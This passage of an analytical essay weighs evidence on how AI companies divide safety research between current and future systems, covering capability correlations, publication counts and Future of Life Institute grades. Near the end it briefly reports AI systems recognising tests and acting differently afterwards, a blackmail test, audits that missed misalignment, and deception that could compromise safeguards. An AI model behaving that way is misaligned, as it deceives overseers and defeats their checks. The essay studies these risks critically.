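They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by their scores on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation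 between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean the rankings were identical.

Ren and colleagues used two benchmarks for alignment. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and in Chatbot Arena, members of the public choose between the replies of two anonymous models. MT-Bench results had a 78.7 per cent correlation with the capabilities score, and Chatbot Arena results had a 62.1 per cent correlation. The correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same, at 79.8 and 61.5 per cent. Capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and the researchers treat anything below 40 per cent as low. They concluded that a company can raise its alignment scores without making its models safer.

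The evidence is much stronger for MT-Bench than for Chatbot Arena. If the capabilities score accounts for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the 12 tests, a typical test should have a correlation of about 84 per cent with it (the square root of 0.708). Of the two, only MT-Bench comes close to this. The correlation for Chatbot Arena is also uncertain. It is based on at most 26 models, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 30 to 80 per cent.

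A high correlation doesn't show that research on RLHF improves nothing except capability. All 26 models had already been through some such fine-tuning, so comparing them can't show what it added. The InstructGPT experiment did show a gain, at least in raters' preferences. However, Ren and colleagues report that some of the best models without chat training did better on MT-Bench than many models with it.

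Ren and colleagues make a more durable point about what counts as safety research. If the worrying cases of misalignment will persist as models become more capable, benchmarks on which capable models automatically do well don't measure those cases. They therefore want researchers to report how closely scores on every new safety benchmark correlate with capability. Two months later, Delaney and colleagues accepted that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research. The term "safetywashing" has since acquired a looser meaning. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index used "safety-washing" to describe companies promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

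If commercial gain explains the distribution, most of the 31 human-feedback papers should be about RLHF and similar methods, with few on debate or other ideas that need years of work. The share of papers about future systems would then be low. The published counts are given only by category, so they can't confirm this.

### Too much attention to speculative dangers

Strauss and colleagues think companies should study what their products do to people, rather than studying models in the laboratory. They blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" (existential risk) ideology. They say research on alignment and evaluation grew out of a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes and treats the model as the source of danger because it might one day act autonomously. They argue that this outlook has even changed how companies approach bias, which companies used to measure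 in practice as a statistical pattern and now treat as a flaw in a model's personality to correct before release.

Strauss and colleagues' most pointed example is Anthropic. In a report covering March 2025, the company described people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political social media bots. Around the same time, it was publicising research on interpretability and on Claude's values, but they saw no proportionate investment in research on safeguards for deployed models. The example is fair if only papers are counted. But finding and documenting the misuse was itself safety work on a deployed model, even though it would not normally appear as a research paper.

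Companies guided by revenue would mostly ignore power-seeking and superhuman systems, which would lower the share of research on future systems. Companies guided by fear of catastrophe would concentrate on these topics and raise that share. Both might neglect harm in use, and Strauss and colleagues set out to measure this neglect, so their finding is compatible with either cause or with both.

The largest categories don't help separate commercial incentives from concern about existential risk. The alignment category includes both work that helps sell products and work on existential risk, so either could explain the growth in alignment papers. Timing doesn't separate them either, because chatbots became a large business and extinction from AI became a prominent public issue within about a year of each other.

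Universities are a better comparison because they don't sell chatbots. If companies neglected high-stakes topics mainly for commercial reasons, universities should cover them far more. By the study's own measure, they cover them only slightly more, in 6 per cent of papers against the companies' 4 per cent. Counting only safety papers, by the same rough method as before, gives about 19 per cent against 12, a real but not enormous gap. Strauss and colleagues add that existential-risk thinking spread to academia through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. If so, the universities' own neglect of these topics could be evidence for the ideological explanation, but it could equally reflect their lack of the data on deployed systems that companies have.

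Breaking the comparison down by topic gives more useful evidence. The table shows the number of papers on each topic per 1,000 papers on generative AI, calculated from the counts in Strauss and colleagues.

| Topic | Universities | Companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 8 | 16 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Commerce | 4 | 3 |
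| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, companies publish twice as much as universities on accuracy and well under half as much on medicine and misinformation. Customers notice hallucinations and coding errors, and fixing them improves the product, while misinformation mostly harms other people. Commercial incentives would therefore explain why companies lead on accuracy and lag on misinformation, which a preoccupation with extinction wouldn't. The evidence is thin, because the company figure for accuracy rests on 24 papers found by keyword, many of which may not be about safety. Still, it supports the commercial half of the explanation more than the ideological half. It also counts against the wider complaint, since inaccuracy is a problem with models already in use.

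Comparing companies would test the ideological half more directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all began with a concern about large-scale risk, whereas Microsoft and Meta did not. If that concern drives research, the first three should devote a much larger share of their safety papers to deception, power-seeking and supervising superhuman systems. Strauss and colleagues already have each paper's affiliations, but they would need to split the alignment category into its parts and add Meta's missing papers.

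### Too little preparation for systems beyond human judgement

Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, drew the opposite conclusion from his experience inside the company. When he left in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety had taken second place to new products, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that OpenAI should devote much more of its capacity to preparing for the next generations of models. He could see budgets and refused requests, which a count of papers leaves out. He was also a party to the dispute over those resources, though later press accounts of the team's computing budget support his claim about computing power.

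His complaint was not simply a demand for a higher future-system share. The work he wanted more of included security, monitoring, robustness against attack and effects on society, as well as superalignment, and much of that would count as current-model research under the two-question rule. He also did not give up on frontier developers. Delaney and colleagues note that he moved to Anthropic to continue research on using AI to help with safety work.

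The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index offers an outside judgement on the same question. The institute gathered public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a 35-question survey, which all four frontier developers answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against one another, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

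In existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and Meta an F. According to the index's summary, no company exceeds a C−, which is true but makes the grades sound better than they are, since the highest is a D+. These grades match those in the comparable area of the December 2024 index, except that OpenAI's was then a D−. All four developers did better on current harms, where they received a B−, two Cs and a D−. This is some evidence against the view that companies attend to distant dangers at the expense of present ones, although the two areas use different kinds of evidence. The grades for current harms depend largely on benchmarks and reported incidents, which the Future of Life Institute says probably understate the harm.

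Grades for existential safety rest on four indicators: a company's strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These three scored above the rest only because of their published research and their support for outside researchers, and their marks were still low because they lacked a convincing plan for using the research. The institute's staff also looked for public plans that gave a numerical probability of alignment or control failing, and found none at the nine companies.

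The same index includes a count of papers relevant to extreme risks, which starts from Stein-Perlman's spreadsheet.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | **46** | **28** | **40** | **9** |

The four companies together published 39 such papers in 2024, 39 in 2025 and 23 in the first five months of 2026. These counts show no sign of a collapse, even after OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team, but the trend is unreliable because Stein-Perlman chose the papers up to July 2025 and the institute's staff chose the later ones. The collection also can't show what share of safety research concerns future systems, because it covers only work that might help with large-scale risks and excludes papers on hallucinations, which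 leaves out most research on current models.

Some of the reviewers' strongest criticism was of the kind of research companies do. One argued that interpretability can't be the main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", and because studying a model's internals ignores the setting in which people use it. A reviewer also questioned the reliance on alignment, because in cases of psychosis, suicide and cyberattack, the model may have done harm by agreeing with the user or obeying a malicious one, so alignment was arguably working too well. This is close to Strauss and colleagues' complaint, though it comes from a panel mainly worried about superintelligence.

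Axios cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that prominent members of the panel share its concerns. A less worried panel might well have given higher grades. Mistral, which received an F overall, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection could also apply to Meta's open models, but it hardly applies to the D grades of the three companies that mainly sell access to closed models.

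Evidence outside the papers also supports the critics. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four developers have weakened earlier promises to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Meta's framework used to list "Stop" as the response at the critical threshold but now allows development to continue with mitigations. Google DeepMind said in its first framework that it would put further work on hold in some circumstances, but the latest versions don't include that commitment.

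A low share of research on future systems would be consistent with the belief that companies neglect those systems and with the belief that they choose research for commercial reasons. Both may be right, since commercial motives could be the reason for the neglect. Counting papers can't show why there is a shortage of research on future systems or whether companies deserve criticism for it. It can't establish that there is a shortage either, because the same 80 papers give a share of 7.5 or 85 per cent. Even if the agreed figure were, say, 30 per cent, whether that was enough would depend on how soon such systems arrive and how hard they are to control.

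### Present models as the route to later ones

Developers usually answer that the two kinds of research are largely the same. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI once treated the arrival of artificial general intelligence as a single transformative moment but now describes it as continuous progress, and one of its stated principles is to look for safety methods that scale. Since 2023 it has also argued for deploying gradually more powerful systems to learn from each. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the one before, the current model's faults are the best available evidence about the next one.

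Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have moved in the same direction. In December 2025 they announced that they were giving up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of what they call pragmatic interpretability. They still aim to make the arrival of AGI go well, but they now measure progress mainly by proxy tasks on existing models. As examples of progress, they cite researchers getting a model to reveal a secret goal and suppressing its awareness of its situation, despite a very incomplete understanding of the model. At Anthropic, Sam Bowman has proposed an engineering approach with continuous testing and several overlapping safeguards, which a company can also build and try out now.

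The history of RLHF gives this view some support, since RLHF moved from research on future systems into current products. Work that starts from theory has been slower. Delaney and colleagues report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of the main supporters of agent foundations, moved away from it after growing pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

The main objection is that some failures may appear only in models more capable than any that exist. Delaney and colleagues explain why ordinary testing may not rule these failures out. Developers mostly judge a model safe by searching for dangerous behaviour and failing to find it, but a limited search is weak evidence about all the situations a model will meet in use. The evidence would be weaker still if a future model could recognise a test, behave well to pass it, and act differently afterwards.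 Delaney and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars produced fewer emissions in official tests than on the road.

Anthropic has already found milder forms of this problem, first when it repeated the blackmail test and again when its pre-release audits missed severe misalignment. Supporters of working on present models can reply that both problems were discovered in present models, where researchers can study them. The disagreement depends on whether the most dangerous failures will first appear in a form we can survive. Careful work on each generation of models may be enough if they all do, but if some don't, developers will need methods that work the first time, and experience with chatbots may give them false confidence.

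Developers' own documents allow for a pessimistic outcome. In 2023 Anthropic set out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, depending on how hard alignment proved to be. Under its current Responsible Scaling Policy, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the research behind its risk assessments and acknowledges that their capacity for deception could compromise the safeguards. If each model helps to check the next, a flaw that one model hides could carry over to its successors.

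If developers use current models to prepare for later ones, many of their papers should address a failure that people have already seen and also state an aim for more capable systems. The two-question rule counts such papers as concerning both current and future systems, but none of the published counts includes that category. A recount that included it could show how often researchers intend their results to apply to later models.

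The distribution could not show whether results from current models carry over to future ones. *Safetywashing* offers a partial check by correlating safety scores with capability, where a negative correlation means that a safety property gets worse as models become more capable. But Ren and colleagues could measure this only across existing models, so the correlation would not reveal a failure that begins only in more capable ones.
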